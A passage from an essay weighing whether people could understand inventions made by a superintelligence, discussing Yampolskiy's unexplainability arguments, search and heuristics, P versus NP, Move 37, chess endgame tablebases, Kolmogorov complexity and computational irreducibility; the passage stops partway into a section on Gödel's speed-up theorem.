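Yampolskiy then gives a more general argument from lossless compression, which means shortening a file so that the original can be recovered exactly. He says an explanation must be simpler than the AI's whole model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. However, no method can shorten every file. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight has no shorter code of its own. The same holds at any length, and no method can shorten even one string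 in 500 by ten digits or more. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the model itself.

The arithmetic is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which look like random noise. A model that has learned to predict something isn't random noise, and the argument doesn't show that any particular decision is incompressible. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin goes further in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity* and presents mathematical facts that no theory simpler than the facts themselves can prove. Useful inventions don't have to depend on facts like these.

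An explanation can also leave things out and still be accurate. Suppose the mortgage network simply adds up points, and an applicant needs 60. Income and debts give this applicant 10 points, and the other ninety-eight facts could add at most 30 in total. "We refused you because of your income and debts" is then completely true, because nothing it omits could have changed the decision. An applicant who scored 59 might have no such short explanation, and in a real network the facts interact, which makes their effects harder to separate. So Yampolskiy is probably right about some decisions. He also argues that an AI that restricted itself to decisions it could explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

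For the second claim, he draws on a theorem about halting problems. A halting problem is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It is easy to write a program that searches for counterexamples to the theorem and stops if it finds one, but mathematicians took over 350 years to prove that the program never stops.

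Charlesworth's theorem concerns an agent (a person, group or machine) and a piece of software that tries to solve halting problems. If the agent can correctly deduce what the software will answer and whether it will be wrong, then the agent can also deduce that the software lacks the agent's ability to solve halting problems. In the informal version of the proof, the agent writes a program that uses the software to predict whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite. The program runs forever if the software answers yes, stops if it answers no, and waits forever if it never answers. The software therefore cannot answer correctly, but the agent can, because the agent knows what the software will do. Charlesworth warns that this version is not rigorous, and the real proof needs a good deal of formal logic to avoid circular reasoning.

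Suppose the software is a perfect simulation of the agent. It would have all the agent's abilities, so the agent cannot make those deductions about it. To draw a conclusion about understanding, Charlesworth needs a further premise, which he calls Knuth's Thesis after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The thesis is that fully understanding something in the physical world requires, among other things, the ability to make deductions about a program that simulates it accurately. If the thesis is true, no agent can fully understand itself. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, concludes that either human thought is not computation or it has a blind spot about itself.

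This limit on self-knowledge applies to a superintelligence as much as to people. Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. Even if that is true, the system could still explain its inventions. Jacob Perkins did not know how his brain came up with the refrigerator, but he still described the machine in a patent.

Yampolskiy has several other arguments for incomprehensibility:

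- **More states than a brain.** A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some minds have many more, so he argues that people can never fully understand them. But a row of 300 light switches has more possible settings than there are atoms in the observable universe, and anyone can understand it. Lengthening the row until it had more settings than a brain has states would not make it any harder.
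- **Unprovable truths.** Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Yampolskiy treats decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as their proofs, so some decisions must lack explanations. He admits that the translation may not preserve meaning. A worse problem is that a statement with no proof in some system has none for an AI that uses the same system either, so the result doesn't separate people from a superintelligence. And it is always possible to prove that a program gave a certain answer, by writing out every step it took, though the proof may be far too long to read.
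- **An intelligence threshold.** *Efficiency Theory*, an earlier paper of his, measures an algorithm by the least intelligence that anyone needs to design or understand it, an idea that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats. He predicts that people cannot understand any concept that needs an IQ above 250. However, IQ scores rank people against each other. On the usual scale, 250 would be the score of about one person in 10²³, so the figure describes how rare such a person would be and says nothing about any concept. Nobody has measured the IQ that a concept requires.

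Yampolskiy's most interesting argument is about types of computer. A finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory, cannot check whether the brackets in a formula match if they may be nested to any depth, but a machine with a growing stack of notes can. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* compares people to the simpler machine, since a person can keep about seven items in short-term memory and an AI might keep a trillion. Yet Yampolskiy grants that people would belong to the same class as the AI if they had infinite time. This is very close to Deutsch's view, so the two mainly disagree about how far people can overcome the limits of human speed and memory in practice. The bracket example also supports Vlerick, because the stronger machine is just the weaker one with somewhere to write things down.

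Yampolskiy concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, but one of his examples suggests otherwise. He says a chess program that sacrifices its queen might explain the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A good player could check those moves and see that the sacrifice works, even though the explanation leaves out the millions of other positions the program may have examined.

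The same is true of inventions. A complete account of why an AI chose a particular refrigerator design might contain billions of numbers, too many for anyone to read. An explanation of how the refrigerator works might still fit on a page. Yampolskiy's arguments make it plausible that people will never have a complete account of every decision a superintelligence makes. They give much less reason to doubt that people could have an explanation of how its inventions work, except when the invention is itself something like a large neural network. A full explanation of how such an invention works could be as unreadable as the account of how the AI chose it.

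### Who has to prove what?

Deutsch thinks that anyone who claims a limit to understanding must explain why it exists. Otherwise, he told Patel, people could make such claims about anything. Someone could say that a humanoid robot reciting a script had replaced Patel a minute ago, and whatever Patel said next could be part of the script. Mathematicians have met Deutsch's standard for undecidable statements by proving that certain questions have no answer within a given system. Even so, he argues, people could understand a law of physics that contained an undecidable function. They could study the function's properties even though they could not calculate all of its values.

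It is fair to demand an argument from someone who says that people will never understand a particular invention simply because nobody understands it yet. But Deutsch also owes an argument for his own sweeping claim that people can understand anything that can be explained. His argument is good on hardware but incomplete on software. Fodor placed the burden of proof on views like Deutsch's, since he could not see how any plausible theory of the mind would guarantee that it could grasp every truth.

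Clear evidence that some inventions are beyond human understanding is unlikely ever to emerge, even if some are. One person learning how an invention works is enough to show that people can understand it, but a thousand people might fail only because they had a bad teacher or too little time.

Applying Deutsch's rule to practical decisions would be a mistake, though. Suppose a government has to decide whether to let a company run a machine that a superintelligence designed. Deutsch may be right that people could understand the machine in principle, but that isn't evidence that anyone understands it now. Whoever claims to understand it should have to show that they do, and the government could ask them to predict how the machine will fail.

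## Why is a discovery harder to make than to follow?

People regularly follow things they could not have discovered. A physics student can learn Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, in a single lesson. Johannes Kepler searched for it on and off for about twenty years because he had to try many wrong ideas before finding the one the student is taught. The effort of searching is also the basis of an argument that people could understand most of what a superintelligence invents.

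### Problem spaces

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, described problem solving as a search through a *problem space*. A problem space consists of a starting point, a goal and all the positions that can be reached by allowed moves. In a proof, the starting point is a set of axioms, the moves are rules of inference, and the goal is the theorem.

In the mid-1950s Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. They contrasted it with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which writes out every possible proof until one ends in the theorem. That method never misses a proof, but it takes far too long for all but the simplest theorems. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem and searched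 for known results of a similar form. Like most heuristics, this approach sometimes failed even when a proof existed.

Simon thought that scientists search in much the same way. With Pat Langley and others he developed BACON, a program that looks for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, BACON tries their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. If some combination stays constant, it reports a law. These rules are enough to get from each planet's distance from the Sun (*D*, in multiples of the Earth's) and the length of its year (*P*, in Earth years) to Kepler's third law:

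| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave the same kind of data, without labels, to 14 people. Four of them found the law, and a fifth came close.

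The program and the volunteers did only part of Kepler's work, though, because the researchers had already picked the two columns that mattered. Kepler had to decide what to compare. He spent years trying to fit the planets' orbits around nested cubes, pyramids and other regular solids, and no rule for combining *D* and *P* would have helped him with that.

A bad heuristic can keep a whole profession from finding an answer. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. The disproof used existing tools, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made less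 progress because they believed the conjecture. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may also spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

Spencer's *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!* describes a two-page AI proof in graph theory that uses only ideas people have had since the 1980s. If the proof is right, mathematicians could have followed it at any time in the past few decades, but none of them found it.

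### Thirty choices

Finding a design can take far longer than reading it. Suppose a design requires 30 choices with 10 options each, and only one of the 10³⁰ combinations works. A machine that tests a trillion (10¹²) combinations every second would need 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 32 billion years, to try them all. On average, it would find the answer after about 16 billion years, which is longer than the universe's age of about 14 billion years.

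Reading the finished design takes 30 steps, one for each choice.

Suppose that a heuristic rules out eight of the ten options for every choice. That leaves 2³⁰ candidates, or about a billion, which the machine can test in about a thousandth of a second. Suppose instead that the design has three stages of ten choices each, and engineers can test each stage separately. Each stage has 10¹⁰ candidates, so the machine needs at most 3 × 10¹⁰ tests, because the numbers of candidates are added instead of multiplied. With both advantages, it needs at most 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 tests, which a person doing one a minute could finish in a little over 51 hours.

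Simon gave a similar example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar would need 50 billion billion tries on average to open it. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500.

Someone who has read the thirty choices can build the device, but to follow how it works they must also know what each choice does. Without a teacher, they could change the choices and see what happens. There are 270 ways to change one choice and 35,235 ways to change two. That is far more than the 30 choices they read, but tiny compared with the 10³⁰ possible designs. If some failures appear only when ten particular choices change together, an engineer would need an explanation, because there are about 10¹⁷ ways to change ten and testing them would take too long.

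Some discoveries also have very long proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports on an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that fills about 17 million lines of code. Readers may also have to find the discovery in the text themselves. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two computer scientists were reading a long OpenAI preprint about multiplying matrices when they noticed a possible solution to another problem, open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced it, and one of the two said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed its significance.

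### Finding and checking

P versus NP is computer science's general version of the question of whether finding is harder than checking. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists think some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

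The travelling salesman problem is in NP when it asks whether there is a round trip through a set of places within a given distance. Any short enough route proves that the answer is yes. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a large example. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could check the length by adding up the distances. But proving that no route was shorter took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years' work by one computer.

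An invention could be similar. People might check quite easily that a superintelligence's engine works, but have no practical way to tell whether a better one exists.

P versus NP is about how quickly answers can be found and checked, not whether anyone understands them. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding those factors took him "three years of Sundays". His audience could check the multiplication in a few minutes without learning why the number has those factors. If someone proved that P equals NP and supplied a fast algorithm, people could find many more answers like Cole's, but the answers would not come with explanations.

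The definition of NP also requires that solutions be quick to check. If doctors have to wait forty years to see whether a treatment is safe, the treatment is hard to check as well as hard to find.

David Manheim, in his exchange with samuelshadrach about opaque technology, noted that problems which are hard in theory are often easy in practice, since real salesmen find decent routes without much trouble. The Swedish example supports him. By June 2003 the researchers knew that no route could beat Helsgaun's by more than 69 units, which is less than a hundredth of one percent. But some problems are hard even to solve approximately. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three different variables. Random guessing meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless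 P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably more than that, even when a perfect solution exists.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a way to measure how much work it takes to produce an object. An object is *logically deep* if it has a short description, but a computer needs a long time to produce the object from that description. In a slightly simplified form, the depth of a string of symbols *x* is

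*D*ₛ(*x*) = the smallest *T*(*p*) among programs *p* that print *x* and have length at most *K*(*x*) + *s*.

Here *T*(*p*) is the program's running time, *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, and *s* is a small allowance for extra length. The allowance keeps the measure from depending on a very slow program when one only a few symbols longer is much faster.

A million zeros are shallow, because a short program can print them quickly. A million random digits are also shallow, because their shortest program just contains the digits and prints them. Bennett's example of something deeper was a book of tables giving the positions of the Moon and planets. It contains little that is not already in the laws of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from doing the calculations. Bennett also proved that no fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep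 one, except by an unlikely accident. A superintelligence would still have to do the work, though perhaps on better computers.

Depth measures how much work it takes to produce an object, so a deep object can be easy or hard to follow. An astronomical table is deep, but anyone who knows Newton's laws can understand where its numbers come from. An endgame tablebase is also deep, because a short program containing the rules of chess could produce it after running for a very long time, but Gwern thought its longest wins had no explanation at all.

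### From heuristics to explanations

samuelshadrach remarked that brute force can solve chess endgames but cannot "invent a microscope". This suggests a more general argument. Real inventions lie in search spaces too large for brute force, so a superintelligence must find them with heuristics. Heuristics work only if the search space has some structure, meaning that what the searcher already knows about some candidates is a guide to others. Structure can be explained. Therefore people could understand whatever a superintelligence finds.

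The point about the number of candidates is hard to dispute. Proteins are chains made from 20 kinds of link, so there are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins with 100 links, and many proteins are much longer. A quantum computer could in principle search *N* candidates in about √*N* steps, which would reduce the thirty-choice example to about 10¹⁵ steps but still leave about 10⁶⁵ for the proteins.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that beats blind guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than guessing on others. So if a heuristic works well on engineering problems, those problems must share some structure that it exploits.

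Manheim argued more narrowly that a superintelligence could not use exhaustive search to invent viruses or nanomachines that are opaque to people. He accepted that chess endgames are opaque to people, but said that computers solve them by exhaustive search, which AI is no better at than humans are, and that the search spaces for viruses and nanomachines are enormous. He still thought a superintelligence could do things that people cannot understand if it often had intuitions like the one behind a famous Go move by the program AlphaGo.

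This is persuasive for entirely exhaustive searches, but a search can be partly heuristic and partly exhaustive. In the thirty-choice example, the machine could try every combination of nineteen choices in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, and would then need heuristics for only the other eleven. People might learn good reasons for those eleven, but learn only that the machine tried every combination of the other nineteen and this one worked.

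The balance between testing options and relying on heuristics depends on how long a test takes. If each test took a day, a million laboratories would need a hundred days to cover eight choices. Unless a superintelligence could simulate drugs accurately, it would therefore have to rely more on heuristics when designing them than when designing something it could test in a fast simulation.

### Move 37

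It is much less clear that structure can always be explained, because a computer can learn a heuristic that nobody can put into words.

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Strong players had generally avoided such moves because they let the opponent take too much territory along the edge.

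One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned from about 30 million positions in human games to predict what a person would play. David Silver, who led the project, said the network estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. This counted against the move, but AlphaGo chose it after looking ahead through many possible continuations and using another network to estimate who was winning in each.

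Manheim was unsure whether move 37 is impossible to understand in a Go expert's terms or belongs to a new style that people can learn. Go professionals have since played similar moves, and they can roughly explain this one, which built influence in the centre that worked well with Black's other stones. That favours the idea of a new style. However, many bad moves also build influence in the centre. AlphaGo calculated that this move was worth the lost territory in this position by using a long search and networks containing millions of numbers, and nobody has reduced that calculation to a rule.

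Chess has a cleaner example of an inexpressible heuristic. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers on positions from 10 million games. The network learned to predict the scores that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had given to possible moves by looking ahead. When the network plays, it scores each legal move without looking ahead and picks the best. It still reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Whatever structure it has found in chess is in those 270 million numbers, which would take a person about eight and a half years to read at one number a second, day and night.

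A discovery can be easy to follow even if the heuristic that found it is not, as with Perkins's refrigerator. If the network moves a knight to a square where it attacks the king and queen at once, any beginner can see why the move is good. A quiet move that is slightly better than the alternatives for hundreds of small reasons is harder to follow. Similarly, a machine that worked because of thousands of tiny adjustments, none of them important alone, would have plenty of structure, but perhaps none that a person could learn from an explanation.

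### Evolution

Evolution also found intricate designs, such as eyes and immune systems, without any explicit heuristic. Mutations change organisms at random, and the changes that help organisms reproduce tend to spread. This cannot have been an exhaustive search, because by one estimate only about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived, far fewer than 10¹³⁰. Evolution works because the search space has structure, which no mind needed to know about. A small change to a living thing often leaves something that can still live, and sometimes lives better.

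Simon argued that such a process tends to produce things made of stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have a thousand pieces. Whenever the telephone rings, they must put down their unfinished work, and it falls apart. One builds each watch in a single go and loses everything, while the other first makes stable units of ten pieces, then joins them, and so loses only a little. If the chance of a call while adding each piece is one in a hundred, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. This should make evolved things easier to understand, because people can study stable parts one at a time.

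Biologists have explained a great deal about organisms, though sometimes the explanation is historical. One of the nerves to a giraffe's voice box runs down the neck into the chest and back up, a detour of several metres that no engineer would choose. The nerve took a direct path in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors and lengthened gradually as necks did.

In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium that they had stripped down to 473 genes, nearly all of which it needed to live or grow well. They did not know what 149 of those genes did. Nobody could explain the genes to them, so this is weak evidence that anything in the cell is beyond human understanding. But the bacterium does show that a search can produce something that works while people still cannot explain about a third of its parts.

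So the argument from heuristics implies only that if a superintelligence finds an invention in a vast search space, the space very probably has some structure that made this possible. It doesn't follow that anyone could explain the structure briefly enough for people to follow.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 two AI companies announced results about 3-SAT that seem at first to contradict the premise that large search spaces take a lot of computation to search. A 3-SAT problem with 100 yes-or-no variables has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations, almost the same number as in the thirty-choice example. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática vigente* (2026) uses this figure to show how fast the number of combinations grows.

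Computer scientists have algorithms that avoid trying every combination. The best take roughly 1.31ⁿ steps for *n* variables, or about 5 × 10¹¹ steps for 100 variables, ignoring smaller factors. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant *ε* greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(*εn*) steps. If the hypothesis is true, people might reduce 1.31 to 1.2 or 1.1, but they could not get as close to 1 as they liked.

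OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October that an AI model had disproved this. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as 2 to the power of

*O*(*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)),

where *O* hides a constant factor. The fraction that multiplies *n* eventually falls below any fixed *ε*, which is all that a disproof needs. But it falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the hidden constant, it is 1 when *n* is 65,536. It does not fall to one half until *n* is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

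At the start of December 2026, OpenAI's claim to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) had strong support but no independent certification. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that OpenAI verified it the next day in Lean, a computer language in which software can check every step. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but it still refutes ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent examination with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. All three say that their participation is not a certification.

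Brunner and colleagues already treat ETH as false, although the examination is not finished. Eurasia Review mentions a preprint of 25 November by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass with another argument against it. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) uses the more cautious word "claimed" in its title. Given two companies' proofs and a successful check in Lean, the hypothesis is probably false.

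Majdoddin (2026) calculates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that neither Anthropic's algorithm nor OpenAI's helps at any size that people could use, but this makes almost no difference to the argument about explanations. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, Anthropic's proven bound beats the best older methods only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Majdoddin's improvements lower this crossover point to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, even his improved estimate of the crossover point is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. OpenAI's main algorithm is exhaustive search until the number of variables passes 2 to the power of about 10.9 billion.

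Majdoddin wrote the preprint with the help of Anthropic's models, but a separate note by Tulsyan also gives 2³³⁸⁵⁸. He argues that better constants would not make the method practical either, since no algorithm built like Anthropic's could gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

Most of the theory of hard problems also survives. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It says that no algorithm can solve satisfiability problems of length *L* in 2^(*L*^(1−*ε*)) steps, for any *ε* above zero. They show that many results that relied on ETH still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH ruled out any method much faster than 2^(*n*^0.5) for finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network once, and the older hypothesis still rules out 2^(*n*^0.49). P versus NP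 remains open because the new algorithms' running times still grow faster than any polynomial.

Impagliazzo told AFP he would have preferred a human to disprove ETH, because a human could have explained the thinking behind it (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard). He said that people who solve a problem also share their thought process, and that this is often worth more than the solution. Experts can follow a discovery from a published algorithm, but they may not learn from it the heuristics they would need to make the next one.

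The algorithms also show a weakness in the argument from heuristics. They would beat exhaustive search on every sufficiently large 3-SAT problem, including those whose solutions have no pattern, because they exploit the fact that each condition involves only three variables. A search can therefore benefit from structure in the question even when the answer has no structure that anyone could explain. The older 1.31ⁿ methods do the same on problems of practical size, so there was reason to doubt the argument well before October 2026.

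## Can a correct result have no short explanation?

Gwern thought that the longest wins in chess endgame tablebases have no short summary, unlike Kepler's third law, which fits on one line. Gwern argued that people who feel they understand the moves of a tablebase's fifty-move checkmate are mostly fooling themselves. Each move is best only because of everything that could happen after it. Gwern compared asking why a move is best to asking why the billionth digit of pi is what it is, and doubted that even an arbitrarily intelligent mind could find an answer.

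### Chess, worked out backwards

A computer builds a tablebase from the end of the game, using nothing but the rules of chess. To find White's wins with a given set of pieces, it does the following:

1. List every legal position with those pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position in which White has a move that leads to a marked one.
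4. Mark every position in which all of Black's moves lead to marked ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, going one move further back each time, until no new positions turn up.

Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is White's turn. If White's king moves to c6, Black can only go to b8 or d8, and the queen then gives checkmate on b7 or d7. The computer finds this win by working backward from checkmate. It marks the two checkmates, then the positions just before them, then the position where Black has only those two moves, and then the one where White's king is still on c5. When the computer can mark no more positions, White cannot force a win from any that are still unmarked.

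A king and queen against a king can be arranged on a chessboard in about 37,000 ways, not counting reflections and rotations. Each extra piece multiplies that number by about sixty. Two programmers completed the tablebase for seven pieces in 2018. It covers about 424 trillion positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes, and nobody has finished the one for eight pieces.

The longest forced checkmate with six pieces on the board takes 262 moves, and the longest with seven takes 549. In 2021 Marc Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position in which the winner needs 584 moves just to reach a decisive capture or promotion. These wins are mostly theoretical, because tournament players can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner would.

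Memorising all 549 moves would not help much either, because they are the best replies to just one defence. A player who knew only those moves would not know how to continue if the opponent defended differently.

### A grandmaster against the database

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had a table covering every position of queen against rook. Chess players had known since the eighteenth century that the queen wins, and thought the win fairly easy. Walter Browne, a grandmaster and six-time US champion, played the queen against Thompson's chess machine Belle, which used the table to defend. He started from a position where perfect play wins the rook or gives checkmate within 31 moves. After 45 moves he saw that he could not do either within the fifty moves the rules allowed, and conceded a draw.

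Browne studied the endgame. Later that month he played Belle again from a different position and captured the rook on his fiftieth move. DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, dates the win to 1978 and points out that its last 16 moves repeatedly use one idea, *zugzwang*, in which a player would be safe if they could pass but has to make a move that worsens their position.

So Browne had learned something he could put into words, though his play was still far from perfect. Later players got further, reducing a table of roughly two million positions to a few pages of a textbook. The grandmaster John Nunn used the tables to divide the win into four phases, in which White breaks down one defensive line after another. The hardest is when the rook stays on the third row from the edge. Nunn thought even a strong player would need to know the method for this phase in advance, because White has to start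 with a move like taking the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board. But a player only has to learn how to win two positions to deal with it.

Textbook authors can do this partly because they sometimes recommend a slower, more systematic win over the best move. A player who needs 31 moves and is allowed fifty has time for that. People still make mistakes, though. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich, one of the world's top grandmasters, had the queen against Dmitry Jakovenko's rook and only drew.

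One reason may be that players rely on heuristics, which fail in some positions. In *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (1992), Jansen analysed how people play this endgame and used the results to write a program that chose awkward defences from the database. On average, people made larger errors against it than against a program that used the database in the ordinary way.

### Two bishops against a knight

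The computer scientist Donald Michie wanted a harder test. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling had proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress, a position the attacker cannot break into. Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, although capturing the knight can take 66 moves.

John Roycroft, a British specialist in endgames, studied this one, and Michie and his colleagues later tested him. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that Roycroft could not master the whole endgame but reached "at least partial mastery". They therefore moved on to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest wins and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private.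 Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the grandmasters were awed by the problem, though some may just have been busy.

The history of queen against rook supports samuelshadrach's suggestion that such endgames may seem inscrutable only because today's AI is bad at writing textbooks. In 1970 nobody could have known that the table could be reduced to four phases and a couple of key positions, and it took a gifted human author to do it. Michie's project was an early attempt to automate this work, with programs that would invent the concepts and then teach them to experts. Computer scientists have since used a partly automatic method to write readable instructions for another difficult endgame.

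But the same history doesn't show that a textbook exists for the 549-move win. A few endgames have turned out to be teachable and one partly teachable, but all of them have far fewer positions than the endgame with that win. Gwern may be right about the longest wins and wrong about endgames in general. Modern chess programs gain very little strength from a tablebase, which suggests that ordinary heuristics and calculation already handle most endgames that come up in real games.

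### Kolmogorov complexity

Bennett's definition of depth used *K*(*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. Mathematicians call this length the *Kolmogorov complexity* of *x* and use it to define exactly what it means for something to have no short description.

*K*(*x*) depends only slightly on the programming language. A translator program of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, so its values in two languages never differ by more than a constant.

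The count behind Yampolskiy's compression argument also gives a general limit on short programs. There are 2^*n* strings of length *n*. To shorten one of them by more than *k* bits, we need a program with at most *n* − *k* − 1 bits. The number of such programs is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n* − *k* − 1) = 2^(*n* − *k*) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^*k* can be shortened by more than *k* bits. With *k* = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. This limit holds even if the programmer is a superintelligence.

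As before, we can infer little about technologies from the count, because useful designs are not typical strings. Plans for a bridge are full of repeated beams and right angles. An ordinary compression program can shrink a file of English prose to less than half its size, which would be almost impossible if the file were a typical string.

A part with no pattern doesn't always prevent understanding. A good encryption key is a string of random digits with no short description, but people can still follow how it works because almost any other digits would have done as well.

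Anything that a computer can test has a fairly short description. Suppose engineers can write a program that tests whether a design for a battery works. Then "the first design in alphabetical order that passes this test" describes a working battery, and it is hardly longer than the test. If a superintelligence's design is not the first on the list, we can add its place among the designs that pass, and those extra digits only pick out one working battery from many. But nobody would learn anything about batteries from such a description. Finding the design this way could also take longer than the age of the universe, as the search through thirty choices would.

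A short program can also generate tablebases, which have the same peculiarity. They seem to lack a description that is both short and quick to use. A player needs a rule that gives the right move within a few minutes, and working out every position backwards from checkmate would take too long.

### Wolfram's irreducible systems

Some systems are hard to predict even if you know exactly how they work. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if no method of predicting what it will do takes much less work than running it.

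Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30. It starts with a row of squares that are all white except for a black one in the middle. Each square's colour in the next row depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. It becomes black if the left neighbour is black and the other two squares are white, or if the left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. Otherwise it becomes white. A child could do this with a pencil and squared paper, yet the colours in the middle column look random. When Wolfram offered prize money for work on the column in 2019, nobody had found a shortcut for predicting its colours or proved that there isn't one.

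If a superintelligence built a machine around an irreducible process, people might have no faster way to predict its behaviour than to run it. The machine would then be hard to rework, because an engineer could not predict what a small change would do and might learn of a failure only when it happened. The superintelligence would have the same difficulty, although it could run many more trials.

People can still *follow* an irreducible system. Anyone who has read the rule above knows how every square in the pattern gets its colour. Irreducibility also rules out shortcuts only for the question that is irreducible, not for every question about the system. Nobody can track each molecule of vapour in a refrigerator's compressor, but engineers can predict the pressure very well because it depends on averages. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems usually contain pockets where shortcuts work.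 He also used Rule 30 as a source of random numbers in his company's software because it lacks a shortcut.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced a result about the lengths of proofs. Some theorems that have very long proofs in one formal system have short proofs in a stronger one, and the saving can be as large as anyone likes. We can see how this happens by considering a statement about itself:

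*S*: "*S* has no proof in ordinary arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

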